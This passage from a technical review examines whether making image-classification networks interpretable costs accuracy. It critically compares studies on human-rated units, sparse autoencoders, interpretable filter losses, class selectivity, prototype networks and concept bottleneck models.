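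*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) matches a network's units with logical combinations of labelled concepts, such as "bed or sofa". It reports that a scene classifier was more accurate on images that activated units with a closer match. A network that judges whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate when such units were active, apparently because the units that a simple rule could describe were relying on misleading shortcuts. A unit can therefore be readable because it detects something useful or because what it detects is too crude.

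### Asking people instead of counting labels

Network Dissection measures how well filters match a fixed list of words. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that matching these words is not the same as being understandable to people. The alternative is to test people directly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach, arguing that many everyday categories have no exact definition, so human judgement is the only standard.

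The largest human test so far is in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new images should activate the unit more. Guessing scores 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were CNNs, but two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them.

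Participants scored about 80% on most models. Neither larger models nor more training data helped, even when the number of training images rose from about one million to 400 million. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of object, ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relation to participants' scores. When the researchers replaced the nine photographs with synthetic images generated to activate the unit, people did somewhat worse on the more accurate models. The abstract's description of modern models as "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy" fits the results for synthetic images better than those for photographs.

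A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. One of the two new images activated the unit about as strongly as possible, and the other about as weakly as possible. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic images they fell almost to chance. Participants could recognise what a unit responds to most, but not how it responds to more typical images.

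Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look. The program picks whichever new image looks more like the strongly activating examples and less like the weakly activating ones. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with human scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also selected units that the program rated very easy or very hard, and 236 new participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

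They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models, and this time more accurate models tended to have less readable units. The correlation between a model's average score and its ImageNet accuracy was about −0.54, which leaves about 70% of the variation between models unexplained. The models differed mostly in how many nearly unreadable units they had. Wider layers tended to be more readable, as in the AlexNet experiments.

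These 835 models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the researchers also followed a single ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. Its average interpretability score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy continued to improve. The researchers suggest that the network first learns to detect colours and simple shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces these with more complicated patterns. This decline is better evidence of a conflict between interpretability and accuracy than the comparison between models, because the network's design and data stayed the same. However, the training did not reward readable units, so the decline does not show how accurate the network could have been if it had.

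Network Dissection might give a different result for the same process. In AlexNet, detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps, or roughly one pass through the images. A filter that changes from detecting blue to detecting boats can add a new concept to Network Dissection's count while becoming harder for people to recognise from examples.

Colin and colleagues found a further problem with the forced-choice test. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, because they could still rule out whichever new image resembled the weakly activating examples. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer's score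 is 27 points above its new baseline and the ResNet-50's is 23 points above, which reverses their ranking. The automated score imitates the same test, so its ranking of the 835 models may have the same bias.

### Finding readable directions after training

Most of these measurements interpret each filter on its own, but a layer can also represent a pattern as a combination of filter responses. Suppose a dog's face activates filters 1 and 2, while a car wheel activates filters 1 and 3. Filter 1 alone is ambiguous, but each combination has a clear meaning. Researchers call such a combination a direction, and they call the idea that a layer can represent more patterns than it has filters superposition. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) points to evidence that CNNs do spread single concepts over several units. This is compatible with the rotation experiment, which showed only that filters are more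 readable than random directions, not that they are the most readable directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding better directions. It is a small extra network that converts a layer's responses into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given input, and then approximately rebuilds the original responses from that list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately with few active features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to work in the 1990s on describing natural images as sums of a few basic patterns.

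The gains for CNNs have been uneven. In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of GoogLeNet, whose filters already had an average score of 0.91, and saw no strong benefit. On a less readable layer of a ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, using ten times as many features as the layer had units. A low score for single filters can therefore mean that a network mixes readable patterns together rather than lacking them. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that superposition affects some CNNs more than others, so tests of single filters can hide real differences between networks.

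If mixing were the only problem, separating features with an autoencoder should make accurate models about as readable as others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested this on six vision transformers. Participants studied images that activate a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four models of about the same size, trained by newer methods for general use, scored between 71 and 80. Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

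Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations between ImageNet accuracy and their three measures of readability ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. None was statistically significant, because with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. These figures are as compatible with the −0.54 found across 835 models as with no relation. The study showed more clearly that models whose features respond to small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. One of the four newer models, DINOv3, was trained to have such features, and it was highly capable and among the more readable of the four. This suggests that training for readability might work, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

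Describing a trained network with new directions doesn't change the network, so its accuracy stays the same. *Making Sense of CNNs* gives this as an advantage over networks that are interpretable by design, which it says always sacrifice some performance. But the unchanged accuracy of a post-hoc method is not evidence that interpretable design lowers accuracy. Post-hoc description also provides less interpretability than design can. Colin and colleagues' autoencoders produced up to 7,680 features per model, far too many for a person to follow at once.

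The features also don't capture everything the network uses. A rotation preserves all the information in a layer, but a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the responses only approximately. In the GoogLeNet experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues had the network classify images from the rebuilt responses and found that it performed worse when the autoencoder had fewer active features. The part that the autoencoder misses plays the same role as the residual described earlier.

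## Training filters to respond to one object part or one class

Researchers can add a term to the training loss, the number that training reduces, to penalize unclear filters. Comparing a network trained with this term to one trained without it tests the trade-off more directly than counting the readable filters that ordinary training produces.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed an early method for training each filter in the top convolutional layers to detect one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. The method uses the same class labels as ordinary training, so nobody has to mark where the heads and legs are.

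### The mask

A filter's feature map is an n-by-n grid of responses. For each of the n² positions, Zhang and colleagues define a template, a grid of the same size that peaks at that position. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the value d steps from the peak is 1 − 4d/n with their settings, but never below −1. On an 8-by-8 map, this gives 1 at the peak, 0.5 one step away, 0 two steps away and −1 from four steps onwards.

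For each image, the network finds the position of the filter's strongest response and multiplies the grid of responses, position by position, by the template centred there. It then sets negative results to zero. Suppose a filter responds with 10 to a cat's head and with 8 to a paw five steps away. The template leaves the 10 unchanged and turns the 8 into −8, which becomes 0, so the next layer receives only the response to the head. The network applies a template to every image, both in training and in use, even if the image doesn't contain the filter's animal.

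### The filter loss

The mask hides the response to the paw but doesn't prevent it. For that, Zhang and colleagues add a loss for each filter. It uses the n² templates and a further one, the negative template, which has the same negative value everywhere and so fits a map with no responses. The loss for filter f is

Loss_f = − Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log[ p(x|T) / p(x) ]

Here T is a template and x is a feature map that the filter produces for a training image. The probabilities p(T) are fixed in advance, and the researchers chose settings that make all n² + 1 templates equally likely. The term p(x|T) measures how well a map fits a template. Each response in the map is multiplied by the template's value at the same position, and the products are added up. The exponential of this sum, divided by the total of these exponentials over all feature maps, is p(x|T). Averaging p(x|T) over the templates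 gives p(x). The double sum is the mutual information between maps and templates, which is high when each map clearly fits one template. Because of the minus sign, reducing the loss increases the mutual information.

The same loss can be written as three terms:

Loss_f = − H(T) + H(T′|X) + Σ_x p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺|X = x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(T) depends only on the fixed probabilities, so it has no effect on training. H(T′|X) is the uncertainty about whether a map fits the negative template or any of the positional ones, T⁺. It is low when the filter responds to only one kind of animal. The last term is the uncertainty about the position. It is one bit if a map fits the templates for the head and the paw equally well, and zero if the map fits only the template for the head.

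During training, the program assigns each filter to the animal whose images activate it most on average. For images of that animal, the loss favours responses near the peak and penalises distant ones. For all other images, it penalises every response. Training also uses the usual classification loss, so the filters must help classify the images too.

### Accuracy fell on some tasks and rose on others

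Zhang and colleagues scored the filters with an overlap measure adapted from Network Dissection. A filter matches a part in an image if their overlap exceeds 0.2, a stricter cut-off than the original 0.04. They calculated the share of images in which a filter matches each part, and used the highest share as the filter's score. For VGG-16 networks that each detect one of six animals from the Pascal VOC collection, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770. It also rose on average for AlexNet and for two smaller relatives of VGG-16, VGG-M and VGG-S.

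The effect on accuracy depended on the task. Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary network and then that of the interpretable one:

| Network | Birds or other images | One VOC animal or other images | Which of six VOC animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.59% → 95.35% | 95.40% → 93.93% | not tested |
| VGG-M | 97.34% → 96.03% | 96.82% → 94.17% | 81.93% → 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 97.24% → 95.82% | 97.74% → 95.47% | 78.15% → 86.13% |
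| VGG-16 | 98.91% → 96.51% | 98.66% → 95.39% | 89.71% → 91.60% |

Accuracy fell in every comparison that involved a single animal, including four more comparisons on a third dataset. VGG-16's error rate on birds more than tripled, from 1.09% to 3.49%. On the six-animal task, all three networks became more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training made the later stages easier, but they did not test this.

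Individual filters became better classifiers even where the whole network became worse. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, used the strongest response of a single filter to decide whether an image showed a bird. Filters from the ordinary VGG-16 were right 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 82.4% for filters from the interpretable version. One possible reason the whole network didn't benefit is that many of its filters detect the same thing. In a network for detecting cats, the researchers labelled 56% of the filters as detecting eyes and 33% as detecting the nose and mouth.

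### What else differed between the networks

The interpretable networks have an extra convolutional layer that the baselines in the accuracy table lack. In VGG-16, this layer contains about 2.4 million weights. The 2019 paper includes a fairer baseline with an ordinary extra layer, but reports only its location instability, or how much the distance from a filter's peak to landmarks such as the head varies between images. For VGG-16 on birds, the ordinary extra layer reduced instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and making the layers interpretable reduced it further to 0.076. About two thirds of the improvement came from having another layer, although the share was smaller on the other collections.

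The extra layer may also explain some of the higher accuracy on the six-animal task. It could improve accuracy less on the single-animal tasks, where the ordinary networks already scored 95% to 99%.

Much of the fall in accuracy on single-animal tasks may come from the mask. With the mask but no filter loss, all four networks were still at least 1.4 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. The mask also inflates the interpretability scores, because the researchers computed them after it had removed every response far from the peak. But adding the filter loss also concentrated the responses. Before masking, 57% of the total response in VGG-16 lay within the area the mask keeps, compared with 37% when the network was trained with the mask alone.

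Some of the baselines were weak. In one test, the networks made thirty yes-or-no predictions per image, one for each animal. The interpretable VGG-M got 97.99% of them right and the ordinary one 96.73%. But if each image shows one of the thirty animals, a network that always predicted "no" would score 96.67%, so beating this baseline is little evidence of a good classifier.

The researchers started every network from weights pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on much smaller sets of animal images, so the experiments don't show whether the method works when a network is trained from scratch. The researchers also left out residual networks, such as ResNet, whose shortcut connections add the output of earlier layers to later ones and so mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. The accuracy table gives one figure per network, without the spread over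 repeated runs.

The method may also work less well with many classes. VGG-16's top layer has 512 filters. That is about 85 per class when there are six animal classes, but only about one for every two classes in ImageNet, which has 1,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy would fall unless the layer had many more filters.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, ran a better-controlled experiment on a simpler property. They measured how strongly each filter prefers one class, whatever the location of its responses. The class selectivity index is

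SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the filter's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A filter that averages 6 on sparrows and 2 on everything else has an index of 4/8 = 0.5. The index is 0 if the filter responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

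Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average selectivity index from the ordinary loss. Training increases selectivity when α is positive and reduces it when α is negative, and α = 0 gives the baseline. They trained 20 networks for each value of α, starting each from different random weights and keeping everything else the same. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and CIFAR-10, which has ten.

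| Network and data | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | 2.0 points higher |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | about 1 point lower |

The accuracy gain in the first row, from 51.57% to 53.60%, is about ten times the uncertainty in either average. Every setting of α from −0.1 to −2.5 improved on the baseline, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the best one. It is still unclear why accuracy rose, since many kinds of penalty can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting.

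Increasing selectivity made all three networks less accurate, even at the weakest setting tested. At a much stronger setting, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the cause was "dead" filters, which stop responding to anything and can no longer learn. They repeated the ResNet20 experiment with a design that prevents dead filters, and most of the loss remained.

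They concluded that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that suppressing selectivity from the start of training reduced accuracy, while suppressing it strongly from epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) had little effect. A network may therefore need selective filters early in training in order to learn, even if it can do without them later.

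### Was the selectivity only hidden?

A network could lower its index without losing any selectivity by rotating a layer's responses, as in the AlexNet experiment. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

First, they compared layers using a distance that ignores rotations. Networks trained with the same α differ somewhat because they start from different random weights, and the 20 networks for each setting gave 190 pairs for measuring this variation. If reducing selectivity merely rotated a layer, its distance from the baseline networks should have been no greater than this variation. The distance was greater for every setting in ResNet20 and for every setting except the weakest in ResNet18.

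Second, they searched each layer for the rotation that would make its responses as selective as possible. On average, the selectivity found this way also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had removed some selectivity rather than shifting all of it to combinations of units.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search recovered about the same selectivity regardless of the penalty's strength. This makes sense because the final classifier has to separate the classes using weighted sums of these responses. The result also limits what the experiment shows about the top layers, which Zhang and colleagues made interpretable. In those layers, the network may have kept its class-selective directions and only stopped aligning them with single filters.

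### Assigning filters to classes with a gate

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, tried to make filters class-specific without fixing in advance which filter belongs to which class. Their network learns a table, called a gate, with a row for each class, a column for each filter and entries between 0 and 1. In some epochs, training multiplies each filter's response in the last convolutional layer by its entry for the image's true class. A filter whose entry for "plane" is 0 can't help to recognise planes in those epochs. A penalty keeps most entries small, but similar classes can share a filter. In the other epochs, the network trains without the gate. The trained network is also used without it, because the true class is then unknown.

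| Network and data | Filters per class | Standard training | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, six VOC animals | 341 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.5 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

Liang and colleagues say the method doesn't reduce accuracy, but the network lost 1.9 points on ImageNet. The gains on the VOC animals and CIFAR-10 are smaller than the standard error of a single measurement on those test sets, about 0.9 and 0.3 points respectively. In the VOC test, the two networks also had different layers frozen during training. The safest reading is that the gate made little difference to accuracy when there were several filters per class and reduced it when there were fewer filters than classes. Results from three different networks can't establish this pattern, but Zhang and colleagues predicted the same pattern for their own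 method.

The researchers also checked that the gate describes what the filters do. They removed the filters that the gate assigned to planes, and the network could no longer recognise planes. A standard network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to them. The gate therefore lets a person predict how a change to the network will affect its output.

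### Why the results differ

Two of these experiments trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The gate did not measurably reduce accuracy, whereas Leavitt and Morcos found that increasing selectivity reduced accuracy immediately, even when they did so only in the last three layers. Part of the difference may be that the gate lets classes share a filter. A wheel detector is useful for both cars and trucks, and the gate can assign it to both. The selectivity index is higher if the detector ignores trucks, so maximising the index discourages a useful filter. The gate also affected only one layer, in one epoch out of three.

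Zhang and colleagues' filter loss doesn't allow animals to share filters, yet accuracy rose on the six-animal task. Unlike the selectivity index, their loss also favours responses at a single location, which may rule out background patterns that don't carry over to new photographs. They applied it at one strength to the top two convolutional layers of pretrained networks, while Leavitt and Morcos trained from random weights and, in their main experiments, changed every convolutional layer. The number of classes can't fully explain the different results, because increasing selectivity also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

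The evidence from Leavitt and Morcos is stronger, because they varied only α and repeated each setting 20 times. The six-animal result will remain hard to interpret until someone repeats the experiment with an ordinary extra layer in the baseline. If the advantage then disappeared, the filter loss would have reduced accuracy or left it unchanged on every task in the table.

### Selective filters are not always clear

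Class selectivity is a poor proxy for the interpretability of individual filters. A filter that detects vertical edges is easy to interpret, but its selectivity index is close to 0 because edges occur in photographs of every class. A filter that responds to snow, fur and sledges could have an index near 1 if only the husky photographs contained them, even though it detects three different things. The index can also be high for a filter that misses most of a class. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a filter that responds to ten photographs of cats and to nothing else, which has an index of 1 although it misses nearly all cats.

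Their results therefore show that pushing filters towards single classes reduces accuracy. They don't show that the more accurate, less selective networks were harder to understand, because nobody tested whether people could name what the filters detected. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses measures that don't depend on class labels. It takes the 50 images that activate a unit most, uses another network to represent their content as numbers, and uses those numbers to score properties such as the unit's clarity. In its experiments, dropout made VGG networks clearer but had little effect on ResNets.

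### Grouping filters by what they detect

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, aim for filters that each detect one visual pattern, whether or not it belongs to one class. They divide each layer's filters into groups before training and add three terms to the loss. These encourage the filters in a group to respond to the same areas of an image, each filter's responses to lie close together, and the network to rely on a few groups. They avoid hard masks, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, arguing that these can limit what a network represents.

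In a test with artificial images of coloured shapes, a small network only had to detect whether a square was present. Its second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 possible colours, shapes and combinations after ordinary training, and for 14 after training with the new terms. The terms can therefore produce readable filters that the task doesn't require.

On photographs, Varshneya and colleagues trained the networks from scratch and counted unique detectors with Network Dissection, adding up the counts for several layers:

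| Network and data | Unique detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 → 185 | 51.14% → 50.46% |
| VGG16, Places365 | 315 → 332 | 54.91% → 54.91% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 → 141 | 56.30% → 55.09% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 259 → 266 | 71.79% → 70.55% |

On ImageNet, both networks lost about 1.2 points of accuracy and gained very few detectors, although the paper reports a loss of under 1% in every case. AlexNet gained far more detectors on Places365, a collection of scenes, and lost only 0.7 points, so the loss of accuracy wasn't proportional to the gain in interpretability. The term that favours a few groups produced most of that gain by itself, raising the number of detectors to 173. The researchers downloaded the ordinary networks for the interpretability comparison instead of training them, so other differences in training may have affected the counts.

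*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also uses groups of filters. The templates in Zhang and colleagues' method can describe only compact, ball-like areas, but the filters in this method can represent image regions of other shapes. Like theirs, it needs no labels for object parts.

### Splitting filters that mix several things

A more recent approach lets training produce mixed filters and separates them afterwards. It starts from *QPM* (2025), a network that assigns five features to each class, where a feature is the output of one filter in the last layer. Each feature either counts towards a class or doesn't, so a person can see which features the class depends on. *QPM* reports accuracy closer to that of an uninterpretable baseline than earlier networks of this type achieved.

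Its features can still combine unrelated concepts. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, trained such networks on a mixture of bird species and car models and found features that were used for both. To split a feature, they record which units inside the network are active when the feature responds, then cluster these patterns. Each cluster becomes a separate concept, and each class keeps only the concepts that its own images show. This separated birds from cars in every feature that had combined them, although the method had no information about which collection each image came from.

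Norrenbrock and colleagues then tested whether the split also improved predictions. For each image, the network listed enough possible classes to include the right one at a guaranteed rate. A better network can meet the guarantee with shorter lists. On ImageNet, with a guarantee of 88%, the lists after splitting were 66% as long as before. After the split, an image of a bird no longer raises the score for a car class that had shared one of the bird's features.

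The baseline is the same trained network before the split, so pretraining, tuning and random starting weights can't explain the difference. For this kind of network, making features clearer improved predictions. But both versions are interpretable by design and limited to a few features per class, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy an unrestricted network would add. The test also measures the length of the lists rather than the accuracy of a single answer.

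## Recognising birds through matched image parts or named attributes

Even a network whose filters all have clear meanings may combine them in ways nobody can follow. Two designs also make the final steps readable. A prototype network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. A concept bottleneck model first describes the photograph in named attributes, such as "black wings", and then chooses a class from that description alone. Researchers have tested both on the same collection of bird photographs.

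The collection, CUB-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species. It also gives the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak and tail, and lists attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The task suits both designs because birdwatchers already tell similar species apart by these details and have names for them. Good results on birds are therefore weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has such a list.

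### Comparing a bird with stored parts

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that Rudin uses as her main example for images. It starts with the convolutional layers of a pretrained network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34. These layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. A prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000 in all.

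For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells, by adding up the squared differences between the two lists. It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, 0.1 gives 2.4, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a wing counts the same wherever it appears. For each species, it multiplies these highest scores by weights and adds up the results.

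Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It uses the usual classification loss, a term that pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct species, and a term that pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other species. In the second stage, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so a person can look up the piece of photograph it stands for. The last stage adjusts the weights and pushes most of the negative ones towards zero, so that a species' score depends mainly on resemblance to that species. No stage requires the positions of beaks or wings to be marked.

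Replacing a learned prototype with a real piece of a photograph could make the network less accurate, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct species scores far enough above the others.

One of their examples is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Chen and colleagues show three of the comparisons for the correct species and three for a similar one:

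| | Red-bellied woodpecker | Red-cockaded woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 |
| Second prototype | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 |
| Third prototype | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 |
| Total for all prototypes | 32.736 | 16.886 |

In each product, the first number is the similarity score and the second is the weight. For the red-bellied woodpecker, the first prototype is a head and the second is a wing. The bird's head closely resembles the stored head, which adds 7.669 points. The correct species has the highest total, by almost 16 points.

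A person can check this arithmetic, which they couldn't do with an ordinary network. But the three comparisons make up only about half of the winning total, so a full check requires reading the others too. The opaque convolutional layers also still determine which heads count as similar.

### What prototypes cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared each ProtoPNet with the same network without prototypes. They trained both on the same photographs, cropped to the bird, and averaged three runs:

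| Underlying network | Ordinary | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.4 points, so chance explains few of these differences. Prototypes improved the two weakest networks and made the others less accurate. The best single ProtoPNet reached 80.2%, about two points below the best ordinary network, which reached 82.3%.

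Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong opaque network that was also given the birds' positions. But combining ordinary networks usually improves accuracy too, and the comparison doesn't include any such combination. Using three ProtoPNets also triples the number of prototypes. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8% and B-CNN reached 84.1%. The most accurate network on these photographs, at 86.5%, highlights parts of the bird but has no prototypes.

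Later prototype networks scored higher, but it was unclear whether this was due to better designs or better-chosen settings. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *This Looks Better than That*, using a framework called ProtoPNeXt. They gave each of several prototype designs twelve days of computing time to search for good settings. Replacing distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, helped most. With this change and careful tuning, the original ProtoPNet became about as accurate as its more elaborate successors.

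These are the results on uncropped photographs for two of the underlying networks:

| Design | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Original ProtoPNet | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 76.8% | 86.4% |
| ProtoPNeXt | 74.4% | 86.4% |

In Deformable ProtoPNet, the pieces of a prototype can shift relative to one another. The ProtoPNeXt figures come from versions that the researchers chose using separate validation images. Choosing the versions that did best on the test images would have given 75.3% and 87.0%. Earlier studies often had no separate validation images, so their results may be slightly too high.

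In the ResNet-50 column, the prototype network is almost eight points more accurate than the ordinary one, but the prototypes may not be the reason. Willard and colleagues started their ResNet-50 from weights trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, and the comparison is fair only if the ordinary network had the same start. They also searched for good settings for the prototype designs but not for the ordinary networks. With ResNet-34, which started from ImageNet weights, ProtoPNeXt was still 1.6 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

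Willard and colleagues then repeated the search for settings that gave both high accuracy and good prototypes. They scored prototypes on whether there were few of them, whether each kept matching the same part of the bird, and whether small random changes to the image left the match unchanged. For ResNet-50, the average of these scores rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.2%. The resulting network had 253 prototypes, compared with 2,000 in the original design. Across all the networks they compared, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. This fits the Rashomon argument, since some prototype networks were much easier to interpret than others of similar accuracy. The comparison can't measure how much accuracy a network loses by using prototypes.

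A more recent design, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use stored parts. It gives each species five output channels, which makes 1,000 channels for the birds. In every cell of the grid, the channels' values add up to a fixed total, so one can rise only if others fall. The network keeps each channel's highest value, then in effect adds up the five values for each species and chooses the species with the largest sum. A person can see where in the photograph each of the five values came from.

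Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on cropped bird images with nine underlying networks, using the same training settings and three runs for each version. OPAL was more accurate than the ordinary network in all nine cases, by 1.4 to 8.2 points. On five collections of bird, car, pet, dog and flower images, it matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons. On ImageNet, which has far more varied classes, it was 0.6 points less accurate.

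The largest gains came against weak baselines. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 72.6% on cropped birds, although Chen and colleagues had reached 82.3% years earlier with the smaller ResNet-34. OPAL raised the ResNet-50 to 80.8%, still below that older result. Both versions used the same settings, which is fair in one sense, but those settings may have suited OPAL better.

Removing parts of OPAL gives a better test of interpretability. Much of its advantage comes from fixing in advance which channels belong to which species, which doesn't make the evidence any easier to locate in the photograph. This change alone raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN, from 84.2% to 85.0%. Two other parts tie the evidence to particular places: the competition between channels and the rule that keeps only each channel's peak. Adding them raised accuracy to 85.6%, and changed it by between −0.3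 and +1.1 points on the other four collections. They also made the channels better at picking out the same part of the bird each time, raising the score for this from 40.3 to 50.5 out of 100. In this design, then, locating the evidence hardly reduced accuracy.

OPAL gains this, but its explanation is weaker because its channels have no stored examples like those ProtoPNet uses to compute its answer. People can look at patches from other photographs that activate the same channel, but the network doesn't use those patches to classify the new bird.

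### Describing the bird before naming it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used named attributes instead of matched image parts. One part of their network, g, predicts 112 yes-no attributes from a photograph x. Another part, f, predicts the species from those attributes, so the whole network computes f(g(x)). For the birds, f is a single layer of weights, so a person can read how much each attribute counts towards each species.

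There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict attributes from photographs, and f learns separately to predict species from the correct attributes.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising the species loss plus λ times the attribute loss.

The number λ sets how closely the middle layer must match the named attributes. If λ is very small, the network can use that layer for something else.

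Koh and colleagues also applied the design to X-rays of knees with arthritis. The attributes were ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and the network predicted the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 3. The errors for knees below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the correct grade:

| Training | Wrong bird species | Error in knee grade |
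|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the attributes | 16.2% | 0.425 |

For birds, the bottleneck clearly reduced accuracy. With joint training, its error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and with the other two methods it was more than six points higher. The fairest baseline is the network in the last row, because it learned from the same attribute labels but did not have to base its answer on them. Compared with this network, the bottleneck's error rate was 3.7 points higher with joint training and about eight points higher with the other methods.

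For knees, the bottleneck was more accurate than the ordinary network. Most of this advantage seems to have come from the extra labels, since the ordinary network also improved when it learned them. The remaining difference, 0.418 against 0.425, is within the variation between runs. The bottleneck therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but there is little evidence that it improved accuracy either.

The attributes fit one task better than the other. Radiologists use these ten features to assign the grade, so the constraint is close to true. With a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model did about as well as the ordinary network with all of them, as expected if the constraint reduced estimation error without adding much approximation error.

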